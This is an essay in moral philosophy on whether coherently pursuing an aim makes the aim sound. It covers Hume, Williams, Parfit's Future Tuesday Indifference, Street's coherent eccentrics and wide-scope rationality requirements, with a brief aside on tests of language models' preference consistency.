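# Coherent pursuit of an aim, the soundness of the aim, and whether logic can guarantee safe outcomes

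## Two questions about a rational agent

In philosophy, "practical rationality" concerns what to do, as opposed to what to believe. Asking whether a person is rational in this sense can mean asking whether their beliefs, wants and plans fit together, or whether there is good reason to do what they plan to do. The two questions usually have the same answer because most people plan ordinary things, and it takes an extreme case to show that the answers can differ.

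The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants to set off a nuclear war more than he wants anything else. He intends to start one and knows that pressing a certain button, and nothing else, will do it. If he then intends to press the button, his attitudes fit together and fit everything he wants. By contrast, suppose a man wants health above all but intends, out of habit, to have a smoke, and so intends to light up. Lighting up fits his intention to smoke but conflicts with the rest of his wants.

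Philosophers disagree about whether the madman has reason to press the button, though they can agree that he is coherent. On a desire-based theory, people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present desires, so he ought to press it. On a value-based theory, their reasons depend on what is worth achieving, whether or not anyone wants it, so presumably he ought not to.

### The terms

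Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's own beliefs, intentions and preferences, whatever they are about. A woman falls short of it if she intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, but does not intend to get on her bike now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) traces the name to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in 2007, but Stephen Darwall had roughly the same notion in his book *Impartial Reason* (1983). He wrote there of principles of "relative rationality", which he needed to argue that not all of an agent's reasons depend on her desires.

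Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are for a belief, an act or an aim. A man who bets his life savings on a horse race normally fails at this, though his beliefs and intentions may cohere.

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, a belief or an aim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a tax on sugary drinks would reduce obesity in children is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce the tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That would be her reason for acting, which philosophers call a motivating reason, but it doesn't count in favour of the tax. Normative reasons can also conflict. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason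 not to. For Darwall (2017), what a person ought to do depends on the balance of such reasons.

Substantive rationality does not require people to know every relevant fact. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, describe two people who each mistake a glass of petrol for gin and tonic. A barman serves the first glass to someone who ordered a gin and tonic, and it looks and smells right. The second glass is in a mechanic's garage, and it looks and smells like petrol. The facts count against drinking from either glass, but only the drinker in the garage is irrational. Fogal and Worsnip conclude that substantive rationality most plausibly means responding to the reasons that a person's evidence supports, since the facts alone would be too strict a standard and the person's own beliefs, however wild, too lenient.

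Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, as when someone who intends to go to medical school signs up for the entrance exam. Its strict core is a requirement of structural rationality. It forbids the following combination:

- intending an end,
- believing that one will achieve the end only if one intends a certain means,
- not intending that means.

Because of the words "only if", the requirement covers only means that the agent believes are necessary. A traveller who intends to go to Alaska, and believes that she could either fly or go by sea, is not incoherent if she refuses to fly. Many philosophers also read the requirement as wide-scope, meaning that it forbids the combination without specifying which part to give up. Suppose the madman loses his nerve, so that he still intends the war but no longer intends to press the button. He is now incoherent, and he can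 fix this equally well by intending to press the button after all or by giving up the war.

A final aim is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. If a woman runs for her health, and wants health for the sake of nothing further, then health is one of her final aims. An aim is sound if there is good reason to have it. Relieving a patient's pain is a sound aim. Fogal and Worsnip illustrate an unsound one with the example of Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, although the counting gives her no great pleasure, serves no other worthwhile purpose and keeps her from better things. Talia also can't be bothered to keep track of how many blades she has counted, though she knows she will never finish otherwise. Keeping track would make her pursuit of the aim coherent, but the aim would still be unsound.

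### Four marks of structural rationality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality lists four features that philosophers often use to tell whether a criticism concerns coherence or reasons.

Judgements of coherence typically concern combinations of attitudes. If someone believes that a shop is open and also believes that it is closed, the fault lies in holding both beliefs, whatever the merits of each. But the philosopher John Broome suggests that a single belief of the form "p and not p" is incoherent on its own. Some bad combinations are also failures to respond to reasons rather than incoherent. For example, a man may reasonably intend to go to a job interview tomorrow, or to wear swim shorts tomorrow, but hardly both.

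People can also agree that a combination of beliefs is incoherent while disagreeing about which part is wrong. Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal, an anarcho-capitalist and someone with no political views can all see that these beliefs are inconsistent. The left-liberal will think Ravi has good reason only for the second belief, the anarcho-capitalist will think he has good reason only for the first, and the person with no political views may have no opinion.

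A critic also doesn't need to know the agent's situation to recognize incoherence. To judge whether someone has good reason to go to medical school, a critic must know something about her chances there, the costs, and whether she would enjoy being a doctor. But if she intends to go, believes she must take the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to take it, the critic can see that she is being incoherent without knowing any of those things.

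Finally, judgements of coherence depend little, if at all, on what the attitudes are about. Believing both p and not p is incoherent for any p. The requirement on means and ends also holds for any end, so it covers the grocery shopper and the madman alike. This is the mark that matters most for the madman, because a plan for a nuclear war is as coherent as a plan for a trip to the shops if the two are equally well made.

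The philosopher Philippa Foot wrote in 1972 that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". In *Immorality and Irrationality*, Worsnip agrees that a villain need not be structurally irrational, but he argues that gross immorality is substantively irrational, leaving aside people who are blamelessly ignorant of what morality requires. Some philosophers dispute each of these claims, and some dispute the distinction between structural and substantive rationality. Some reserve the word "rationality" for coherence alone, while others regard coherence as a side effect of responding well to reasons.

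### Three senses of "logic"

"Logical" can mean at least three things, so the idea that a logical agent will behave well is hard to assess without knowing which one is meant.

It can mean consistency of beliefs and intentions, which is most of what structural rationality covers. Even this matches logic in the textbook sense only loosely. A smoker who believes he ought to quit but does not intend to has not contradicted himself, yet most philosophers count him as irrational. Conversely, an author may believe every claim in her book and admit in the preface that it must contain an error somewhere. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but she seems reasonable in holding them.

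"Logic" can also refer to the axioms of rational choice, the conditions that decision theorists place on an agent's preferences as a whole. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, give completeness and transitivity as examples. Completeness requires that, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The point of such conditions is to make a utility function possible, that is, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents the agent's preferences. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no numbers will do the job, since they would have to satisfy

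u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

An agent who satisfies the full set of axioms chooses as if they had multiplied the utility of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, added up the results for each act, and picked the act with the highest total. The madman can meet this standard with a simple utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome that includes a nuclear war and 0 to all the others.

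Researchers now run tests of this kind on language models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models complied with the axioms at consistently higher rates with a "thinking" mode on than without it, and that steering the models towards emotions lowered their compliance only slightly. Such a result is evidence that a model's preferences are orderly, but it doesn't show whether anyone should want the model to have them. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes these two faults, irrationality and misaligned values, in its title.

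The remaining candidate is formal proof about a system. Engineers write a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do, and then prove mathematically that their model of the system meets it. For instance, they might prove that a missile launcher fires when someone presses the button and at no other time. That proof would still be valid if a madman pressed the button.

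### Safe outcomes and good outcomes

An outcome is safe if nobody comes to serious harm, and good if it contains something worth having. Talia's afternoon in the garden is safe without being good. A vaccination campaign that saves thousands of lives and gravely injures a handful of people may well be good on balance, but it is not safe by this strict standard.

A safe outcome also doesn't depend on a sound aim. If someone disconnects the madman's button, the world is safe from him even though his aim hasn't changed. And a well-meaning agent can do terrible damage. In an example of Judith Thomson's, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reasons for action, a person comes home and flips the light switch. Through a coincidence nobody could have foreseen, this causes a small lightning flash in the neighbour's home and burns the neighbour badly. There was nothing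 wrong with wanting some light, and the person had every reason to think the switch would provide it.

Safety looks easier to guarantee than goodness, because engineers can list events that must never happen and try to prove that a system will not cause them. But someone still has to decide which harms are serious enough to list, and neither consistency nor the axioms of rational choice determine that. Guaranteeing a good outcome would also require knowing which aims are sound.

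### Can reason judge an aim?

Philosophers have given four main answers, which differ in what they say about the madman. Those in the tradition of David Hume hold that reasoning can assess only the means to an aim. It can show the madman which button works, but whatever is wrong with wanting the war, it is not a mistake in reasoning. Realists about reasons, such as Derek Parfit, hold that some facts count for or against an aim whatever the agent wants, so the deaths of millions are a reason against the war even if the madman wants it. Some followers of Kant try to reach the same verdict from consistency alone. They argue that anyone who acts at all is already committed to principles that lead to morality, so the madman is inconsistent even if his plan is coherent. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas would test an aim through discussion in which each person has to offer reasons that the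 others are free to accept or reject, so the madman would have to justify his war to the people he means to kill.

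## Whether a final aim can be irrational

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason and desire never fight, because reasoning alone doesn't give anyone a motive. He therefore rejected the common description of a man tempted by another drink as torn between his reason and his desire. If Hume was right, a final aim can't be irrational, and the madman who wants a nuclear war for its own sake has made no mistake in wanting it.

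### Hume on reason and passion

Hume used the word "passion" for all desires and emotions, including mild ones. He argued first that reasoning only directs passions that people already have. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. If he cared about neither the debt nor anything else that the total might affect, the arithmetic wouldn't move him to act. The same is true of reasoning about causes. Learning that a medicine cures a disease won't move someone to act if she doesn't care about the medicine or the disease.

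Hume inferred that reasoning can't hold a passion back either. Whatever stops the man from having another drink must oppose his desire for it, and anything that can oppose a desire could also have moved him by itself. Reasoning can't move him by itself, so another desire must be stopping him, perhaps for a clear head in the morning. He used reasoning only to learn that another drink would leave his head foggy. This is why Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

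Hume next argues that a passion can't be contrary to truth and reason. He thought that only an idea that disagrees with the thing it copies can be, and a passion isn't a copy of anything. A belief is false if the world isn't the way the belief represents it. But for Hume, an angry man is just in a certain state, much as he might be thirsty or "more than five foot high", and that state represents nothing, so it can't be false.

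Hume allowed that a passion may be unreasonable in a loose sense, if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist or if the person acts on it by means that won't work. A man may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and stop longing for it once someone convinces him that it isn't. But even then, Hume held, the man's judgement about the fruit is unreasonable, not his longing. Where there is no false judgement, reasoning has nothing to correct. In Hume's most famous example, it is "not contrary to reason" for a man to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". The same is true if he chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort, or prefers a good that he admits is the lesser one. Hume wasn't recommending selfishness, since on his account self-interest is no more rational than a wish to end the world.

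Hume could also explain why people feel that reason and desire conflict. Some passions, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are calm and cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reasoning. When a tired father gets up to see to a crying baby, he may feel that reason has overruled his wish to sleep, but on Hume's account his affection for the child overruled it.

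The weakest part of this argument is the claim that passions represent nothing. Anger usually has an object, as when a man is angry with his brother about their father's will. The madman wants a war, and he must be able to picture a war to want one. Later Humeans usually make the point differently, with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, he should change the basket, whereas the detective should change his list if it doesn't match. A desire is like the shopper's list and a belief is like the detective's, so a desire isn't mistaken just because the world doesn't match it.

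Even with this repair, it doesn't follow that a desire can't be unreasonable. A belief is unreasonable when someone holds it without good reason, whether or not it is true. If a man reads in his tea leaves that it will rain tomorrow, his belief is unreasonable even if it rains. Similarly, there might be no good reason to have a particular desire, even though desires can't be true or false. Hume excludes this possibility only because he assumed from the start that reason deals only with truth and falsehood.

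Hume's definition also fits poorly with instrumental rationality. Suppose a woman wants to go to medical school, knows that she must sign up for the entrance exam and doesn't sign up. She has made no false judgment, so on a strict reading of Hume she hasn't gone against reason. Many philosophers in his tradition think she has, so they already accept a standard of rationality that his argument doesn't supply.

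### Reasons that can move the agent

The view spread beyond philosophy. Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel prize for his work on how economic organisations make decisions, wrote in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) that reason is wholly instrumental. He called it "a gun for hire" that people can use for any goals they have, good or bad. This view suits social scientists who want to predict what people will do and don't need to judge their goals.

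Parfit wrote in *Rationality and Reasons* that desire-based theories were the most widely accepted, and that economists and other social scientists often define rationality in terms of desire. He described two versions. On the simple version, a person has a reason to do something if and only if it might help to fulfil one of her present desires. On the deliberative version, she has a reason to do it if and only if she would be motivated to do it once she knew the relevant facts and had gone through some process of deliberation.

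Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for a deliberative version in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a glass of petrol for gin. The man wants to drink what is in the glass, but Williams denied that he has a reason to, because the desire rests on a mistake. On this view, reasons depend on what someone would want after correcting such mistakes, and Williams asked whether they could depend on anything more.

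Williams argued that a fact is a reason for a person to act only if she could come to care about it by deliberating soundly from the motives she already has. He reasoned that if something is a reason for her to act, it must be possible for her to act for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain what she did. But nothing explains what a person does unless it connects with something that moves her. Williams counted loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation among her motives, as well as desires in the narrow sense.

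Williams's example was Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has reason to join the army, because his forefathers were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. Suppose that nothing he cares about would lead him, on reflection, to care about the family tradition. His family can say that they wish he cared, or that he is a disappointment to them. But Williams thought that if they say the tradition gives him a reason to enlist, they are either saying something false or expressing their wish or disappointment in a misleading way.

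This argument doesn't rely on Hume's claim about representation, and it fits the ordinary thought that someone's reasons must be of some use to her in making up her mind. Its weak point is the phrase "deliberating soundly". Christine Korsgaard objected in 1986 that a reason need only be able to move people in so far as they are rational. If rational people would care about certain things whatever motives they began with, those things could give Owen reasons and still meet Williams's condition. Hume and his critics disagree about whether rational people would care in this way, and Williams's condition alone can't settle that question.

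### How much criticism the view allows

Hume's claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger makes his view sound more permissive than it is. Most bad aims are connected to the agent's other desires, so a desire-based theorist can find fault with them without judging what is worth wanting.

Many aims rest on false beliefs. A man wants to ruin a colleague because he thinks she stole his work. If she didn't, someone can show him that, and he then has no reason to want her ruin unless he also dislikes her for something else. Other aims turn out not to be final. A woman who has worked for years towards a promotion may find, if she thinks about it, that she wanted her colleagues' respect, and that the promotion won't make them respect her more.

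A person can also be poorly informed about what something would be like. A student may want to be a surgeon and know the hours and the pay, but never have stood in an operating theatre. Williams included imagination in deliberation. If the student pictured the work properly, she might find that she couldn't bear it, and her informed desires would then be against becoming a surgeon.

Desires also conflict. Someone may want both to emigrate and to have lunch with her parents every Sunday. On Hume's view, reasoning can't establish which of these matters more, but it can show her that she can't have both and what she would give up by choosing each. If one desire is much stronger, acting on the other goes against her desires as a whole, as smoking does for the smoker who wants health above all. Richard Chappell writes in *Parfit's Ethics* that a sophisticated subjectivist, meaning a defender of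 a desire-based theory, might also require that a person's desires avoid arbitrary distinctions.

Regret is harder to account for on a theory that looks only to a person's present desires. Suppose a young man plans to get his girlfriend's name tattooed on his neck and knows that he'll probably regret it. On this theory, the regret counts against the tattoo only if he now cares how he will feel in ten years. The theorist can let the man's future desires count too, but then needs to explain why desires he doesn't yet have should count if his reasons come from what he wants.

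The nuclear madman would probably fail one of these tests. He may believe that a war would purify the world, or have no real idea of what it is like to die of burns, or be fond of a sister who lives in a city. But we can imagine someone who would pass them all. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a more orderly version of Caligula, the Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty. This Caligula wants other people to suffer for its own sake. He knows exactly what their suffering is like for them, has no conflicting desires and will never regret anything he does. Kant and, in the twentieth century, Alan Gewirth argued that even someone like this must be inconsistent. If they were wrong, a desire-based theorist has to accept that this Caligula has reason to torture people and no reason to stop.

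Williams accepted something like this. He later imagined a man who treats his wife badly, sees nothing wrong with it, and would not be motivated to change by any amount of sound deliberation. Other people may call the man selfish or brutal, and they may be right. Williams denied only that the man has a reason to be nicer. On this view, people likewise have plenty of reasons of their own to hate Caligula and lock him up, but Caligula himself isn't overlooking anything.

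### Future Tuesday Indifference

On Parfit's view he is overlooking something, and this kind of mistake is easiest to see in a case unrelated to morality. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure that will come on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would.

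In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit described a choice such a man might face between mild pain on Monday and great agony on Tuesday. The man chooses the agony. Suppose the mild pain scores 1 and the agony 10, and he multiplies each score by the weight he gives the day, which is 0 for a future Tuesday and 1 for any other day. The mild pain then counts for 1 × 1 = 1 and the agony for 10 × 0 = 0, so he is choosing the lesser pain by his own reckoning.

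He makes no mistake of the kind that Hume recognized. He knows how much the agony will hurt, that he will be the one to feel it, and that on Tuesday he will wish he had chosen differently. Parfit thought that he gets his reasons wrong. He has a reason not to prefer Tuesday's pain, because it will be much worse, and its coming on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Parfit's claim is about which preferences there is reason to have, and it allows that someone could have this one. Someone can therefore agree with Parfit and still accept Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about which goals an intelligent agent could have.

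Parfit compared this imaginary indifference to Tuesdays with a common attitude. People put off an ordeal, such as a visit to the dentist, even though they know the delay will make it more painful. They care less about a pain because it is further away. Parfit thought this was the same kind of mistake, only less obviously arbitrary.

A desire-based theorist might accept that the man is irrational and attribute this to incoherence. If pain on Monday is worth avoiding, and pain on Tuesday feels no different, then it is inconsistent to care about one and not the other. Chappell replies that the man could easily become consistent by no longer caring about future agony on any day of the week. That would remove the arbitrary distinction, but it would hardly make him more reasonable.

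Another response is that reason requires only that people's aims serve their own interests over their whole lives. This would make the man's choice of agony irrational without giving him any reason to care about other people. Parfit rejected this view using the case of someone who chooses a painful death to save several others, knowing that he could otherwise have had a good life and felt no remorse. He has chosen what is worse for himself, but it is hard to see why that makes him irrational.

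Parfit also argued that the self-interest theory is unstable. Its defenders say that a person must not care less about a pain just because it will come later, since it will feel just as bad then. But a pain also feels just as bad when somebody else has it, so by the same argument she must not care less about other people's pain. And if she may ask why she should give something up for other people, she may just as well ask why she should give it up now for the person she'll be in thirty years. Parfit concluded that a theory of rationality should either favour both "me" and "now" or favour neither.

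### The argument from agony

Parfit's own theory was value-based, meaning that reasons come from facts that make something worth achieving. If a woman's friend is in pain, what the pain is like for him gives her reason both to help and to want to help. Her wanting to help isn't part of the reason, so she would still have the reason if she didn't want to.

This usually leads to the same advice as a desire-based theory, because people mostly want things that are worth having. Parfit also agreed that some reasons depend on desires indirectly. If a man badly wants to see a football match, he will enjoy it if he goes and be miserable if he doesn't, and the enjoyment and the misery give him reasons to go. The theories give different advice when someone wants something that would do nobody any good, or has no desire for something that would be good.

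So suppose that someone knows all the relevant facts, has deliberated as well as anyone could and still doesn't care about agony that he will suffer next month. Parfit's argument against desire-based theories, from *On What Matters* (2011), needs only two premises:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony, and to try to avoid it.
2. If desire-based theories were true, this person would have no such reason.

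It follows that desire-based theories are false. The argument is compatible with agony being worth accepting for the sake of something else, as in a life-saving operation without anaesthetic. It also doesn't apply to masochists who get pleasure from some pains. Chappell suggests reading "agony" as an entirely bad experience, with no such benefit.

David Sobel defended desire-based theories against this argument in 2011. When the agony comes, the person will presumably want it to stop, so he will then have a reason to end it. Sobel suggested that if someone will later have a reason to get something, he now has a reason to help bring it about. The person would then have a reason to take precautions today, and premise 2 would be false as far as his actions are concerned.

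This gives the right answer about precautions, but Chappell sees three problems with it. It makes a person's reasons depend on desires he doesn't have yet and may not care about having, which is hard to reconcile with Williams's idea that reasons must connect with a person's current motives. It also gives him a reason to act without giving him a reason to want to avoid agony. And if desires give reasons no matter what they are for, then a future desire to be in agony for no purpose would count as much as an equally strong desire to escape it.

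A related puzzle is where reasons start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often say that reasons "transmit" from ends to means, so if there is reason to cure a patient, there is reason to fetch the medicine. Chappell asks why there would be reason to pursue an end that nobody has any reason to want, and compares a purely desire-based theory to an irrigation system with no water. A defender of such theories could answer that the desire itself supplies the reason. People who want something don't normally look for a further reason to want it, and on Parfit's view justification has to stop somewhere too.

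The agony argument therefore depends heavily on premise 1. That premise is about as plausible as any claim about reasons could be, but nothing else in the argument would persuade a theorist who rejects it.

### Street's coherent eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street does reject it. In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), she discussed Parfit's man alongside other coherent eccentrics, such as Gibbard's Caligula and a man devoted to counting blades of grass. On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on the values she happens to start from and what follows from them, so if the eccentrics are fully coherent, they have reason to do the strange things they do. Street thinks this sounds absurd mainly because readers don't imagine the eccentrics in enough detail. They picture an ordinary person with one odd preference added, and such a person would be in conflict with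 himself.

She asked what a man with Future Tuesday Indifference would really be like. Suppose that his preferences change at midnight, as in Parfit's description. On Monday he arranges the agony, and on Tuesday he would do anything to call it off. He is then like several people who take turns with one body, and the Monday man is plotting against the Tuesday man. That looks bad, but perhaps because he is hurting someone against that person's will, which is a different fault from irrationality.

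Suppose instead that he doesn't mind the pain on Tuesday either. Street called this character Indy and imagined that some bizarre evolutionary history had made him detached from pain on Tuesdays. He notices the sensation without distress, as a Buddhist monk might when touching hot coals. Indy is odd, but it seems sensible of him to book his operations for Tuesdays, and it is hard to say what he has got wrong.

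Chappell answered her in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). He argued that Indy seems reasonable because Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no way of telling the date, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. His preferences may follow how pain affects him, which happens to vary with the day of the week.

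Chappell isolated the preference that Parfit had in mind by imagining a man whose psychology is the same every day and who doesn't care about a pain if he thinks of it as falling on a Tuesday. If he wrongly believes that it is Wednesday, the pain is as agonizing as ever. He must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, a machine that can produce any experience will make him believe at the time that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. A man who is truly indifferent to pain on Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering.

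Street could say Indy would choose the moderate suffering, but then he does care about suffering on Tuesdays and isn't an example of the attitude she set out to defend. If she says he would choose the intense suffering, he no longer looks reasonable.

Chappell's case makes it likely that Indy seemed sane because of his monk-like calm. It doesn't prove that a man who takes the intense suffering is mistaken. Chappell's ground for calling him mistaken is that taking it seems irrational, and Street can reply that he is just a more extreme eccentric. But her reply has an uncomfortable consequence if, as Williams held, desires that rest on false beliefs give no reasons. While the machine is running, the man is in agony and wants it to stop only because he has a false belief about the date, so he would have no reason to want his agony to stop.

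Imagining the details helps Street less with Caligula than with Indy. Indy's pain on a Tuesday turns out not to be so bad for him, but the pain of Caligula's victims is just as bad however vividly one imagines Caligula. Street can say that no human being meets the conditions. Real tyrants want loyalty, company and someone's good opinion, and their cruelty usually conflicts with one of these. A creature who wanted nothing that conflicted with torture would be more like a dangerous alien than a bad man. People might find it less strange to say that he has reason to torture, though they would still have every reason to stop him.

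### What each side has to explain

Parfit and Street could agree on every ordinary fact in these cases, including what the man wants, how much the agony will hurt and what he would want after the best possible deliberation. Neither of them would choose as he does. They would still disagree about whether the agony is a reason for him to choose the mild pain. Parfit thinks it is, because of what agony is like, while Street thinks it is only if that reason follows from something the man values.

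People who know the same facts and argue in good faith often disagree about what is worth pursuing. A desire-based theory can explain this disagreement by their different desires. It is harder to explain on that theory why they think there is something to argue about. People who prefer strawberry ice cream don't think chocolate lovers are mistaken, but people who think Caligula should care about his victims do think he is mistaken. On a value-based theory, they may be right about Caligula, but defenders of the theory then have to explain why so many mistakes about value persist despite so much discussion.

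Objectivists, who deny that reasons come from desires, also have to explain matters of taste. People who like different flavours of ice cream have reasons to choose differently, and a natural explanation is that they want different things. Parfit and T. M. Scanlon said instead that the reasons come from the pleasure of eating. David Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, rejected both of their accounts and concluded that nobody yet had a plausible alternative to explaining such reasons by desire. One difficulty with appealing to pleasure is that a taste seems to be pleasant partly because the person likes it, and liking something is much like wanting it.

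Reasons also have to connect with motives, and a desire-based theory builds that connection in. J. L. Mackie thought it would be very strange if there were facts about value that nobody could recognize without being moved to act. Parfit told Cogito that he didn't believe in such facts, because beliefs about reasons don't always move people. He borrowed Korsgaard's example of a woman so depressed that she cares about nothing. She may still believe that she has a reason to do something, because she will regret it later if she doesn't. Parfit added that when such beliefs do move people, it may be because most people have a standing desire to do what they have reason to do.

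This answers Mackie, but it means that Caligula could come to believe he has every reason to stop, and still carry on. The depressed woman is a problem for desire-based theories. On the simple version, she has no reasons at all while she cares about nothing, which seems wrong. On the deliberative version, she has a reason to get help only if good deliberation would make her want it, but she could deliberate well and still be too depressed to want it.

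Street has also asked how anyone could know about reasons that don't depend on desire. Natural selection shaped human values. Parents who cared whether their children lived had more descendants than parents who didn't, whether or not there is any independent truth about what is worth caring about. If there is such a truth, she argues, having the right values would be as lucky as winning an enormous lottery. A defender of Parfit can reply that every ticket in a lottery has the same chance of winning, but nobody has shown that every possible set of values is equally likely to be true. It seems much more likely that agony is bad than that counting grass is important.

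Parfit also said, in the Cogito interview, that people who find independent reasons too strange to believe in should give up reasons for belief as well, and with them philosophy and science. To answer him, Street and her allies must either say that evidence, too, gives reasons only to people with suitable values, or explain why belief is different from desire. Parfit's defenders must explain what entitles them to rely on their own convictions about agony, given that a coherent grass-counter could be just as sure about grass.

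## Coherence and reasons as separate demands

Someone could accept everything Parfit said about agony and still find a desire-based theory appealing, because it seems irrational to pursue an end and refuse the means, whatever the end is. If people who refuse the means are ignoring a reason, then everyone has reasons to take the means to their ends, even when the ends are terrible. In *Impartial Reason*, Darwall agreed that refusing the means is irrational, but denied that anything follows from this about what people have reason to do.

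### Jo and the cleaver

The argument runs as follows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality:

1. It is irrational not to intend what one believes to be the means to one's ends.
2. So a person who doesn't intend those means is failing to respond to her reasons.
3. So her reasons depend on her ends.

In an example adapted from Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible. She believes this would be with a cleaver, but she doesn't intend to use one. Jo is irrational, so by step 2 she is ignoring a reason, and it can only be a reason to kill Jay with a cleaver. Nothing about Jay gives her such a reason, so it must come from her own intention.

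Worsnip points out in *Immorality and Irrationality* that this line of thought would leave very little of morality. If Jo is irrational not to intend to use the cleaver, her reason to use it must be strong enough to outweigh the moral reasons against it. The same would be true of anyone whose end required something immoral. Moral reasons would then be outweighed in every such case, and there would be little point in saying that they exist.

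Darwall rejected the move from step 1 to step 2. On his view, Jo is at fault simply because her attitudes don't fit together, but the requirement of coherence she breaks doesn't imply that she has any reason to use a cleaver. He said the same about the principle that people should maximize expected utility, given their own preferences and probability estimates. Someone with vile preferences who fails to maximize is incoherent, but she may have no reason to do what would satisfy those preferences.

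Beliefs work in a similar way. Suppose Ali believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself can't fly. These beliefs are inconsistent, so he has made a mistake beyond thinking he is Superman. But few people would say that his first two beliefs give him good reason to think he can fly.

The move from step 2 to step 3 is also open to doubt. A patient who wants to get well but won't take her medicine may be ignoring a reason, but that reason could come from the value of health and not from her wanting it. *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (Raz 2005) defends a general view of this kind, using the example of Annabel, who cares about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old. She has reason to feed the child, and it would be very strange to say she has no reason to buy food. So people can have reasons to take the means to something worthwhile even when it isn't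 one of their ends. Raz also holds that adopting a worthless end doesn't create a reason to take the means to it.

### Bootstrapping

In philosophy, "bootstrapping" is the idea that merely having an attitude, however bad, could give someone reasons to adopt other attitudes that serve it or follow from it. Suppose a tyrant intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If bootstrapping worked, he could give himself a reason to kill the rival just by deciding to stay in power. Raz thinks a would-be murderer plainly can't create a reason to poison someone by making her death his goal.

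Bootstrapping would make it far too easy to justify beliefs as well. John Broome pointed out that every proposition entails itself. If a belief gave people good reason to believe whatever it entails, every belief would justify itself, including Ali's belief that he is Superman.

### Narrow and wide scope

Whether a requirement of coherence leads to bootstrapping depends partly on how it is stated. A smoker who believes he ought to quit but doesn't intend to breaks one such requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life, to illustrate two ways of stating this requirement. B stands for "Ava believes that she ought to extinguish human life", I for "Ava intends to extinguish human life", and R(...) for "rationality requires that ...".

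The narrow-scope version is

B → R(I).

In words, if Ava believes that she ought to extinguish human life, then rationality requires her to intend to do so. The wide-scope version is

R(B → I).

This means that rationality requires the following of Ava: if she believes that she ought to extinguish human life, she intends to do so. Here the whole conditional is inside the requirement. Since a conditional of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, the wide-scope version amounts to

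R(not both B and not-I).

It forbids Ava to have the belief without the intention.

Ava has the belief, so B is true. On the narrow-scope version, R(I) follows by modus ponens, which infers q from "p" and "if p then q", so rationality requires Ava to intend to extinguish human life. If people also have reason to do whatever rationality requires, then by forming a crazy belief she has given herself a reason to plan the end of humanity.

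On the wide-scope version, R(I) doesn't follow. Ava has to avoid a certain combination, and she can do that by giving up the belief. To get back to R(I), one would need a further axiom, which logicians call factual detachment:

If p, and R(p → q), then R(q).

Many philosophers reject this axiom, and drunk-driving law shows why. The law requires that people be sober if they drive. A man driving home drunk is breaking it, but it doesn't require him to be sober, because he could also comply by pulling over and walking. Similarly, Ava could comply by giving up her belief.

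Defenders of the narrow-scope version, such as Niko Kolodny and Mark Schroeder, object that these two ways of complying aren't equally rational. Suppose a man believes he ought to apologize to his sister but doesn't intend to. It would be rational for him to form the intention because he believes he ought to apologize. If he decides that he owes her no apology just because he notices that he isn't going to make one, he is deceiving himself. The wide-scope version allows either change.

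Defenders of the wide-scope version reply that a separate rule forbids basing certain attitudes on others. Wishful thinking seems to break such a rule. Someone can coherently want to be popular and believe that they are, but it is irrational to believe it because they want it. The man who talks himself out of the apology makes a similar mistake. Ava wouldn't make it if she gave up her belief because she saw how bad her grounds for it were. This reply seems right to me in Ava's case, but it means that the wide-scope requirement can't be a complete guide to reasoning.

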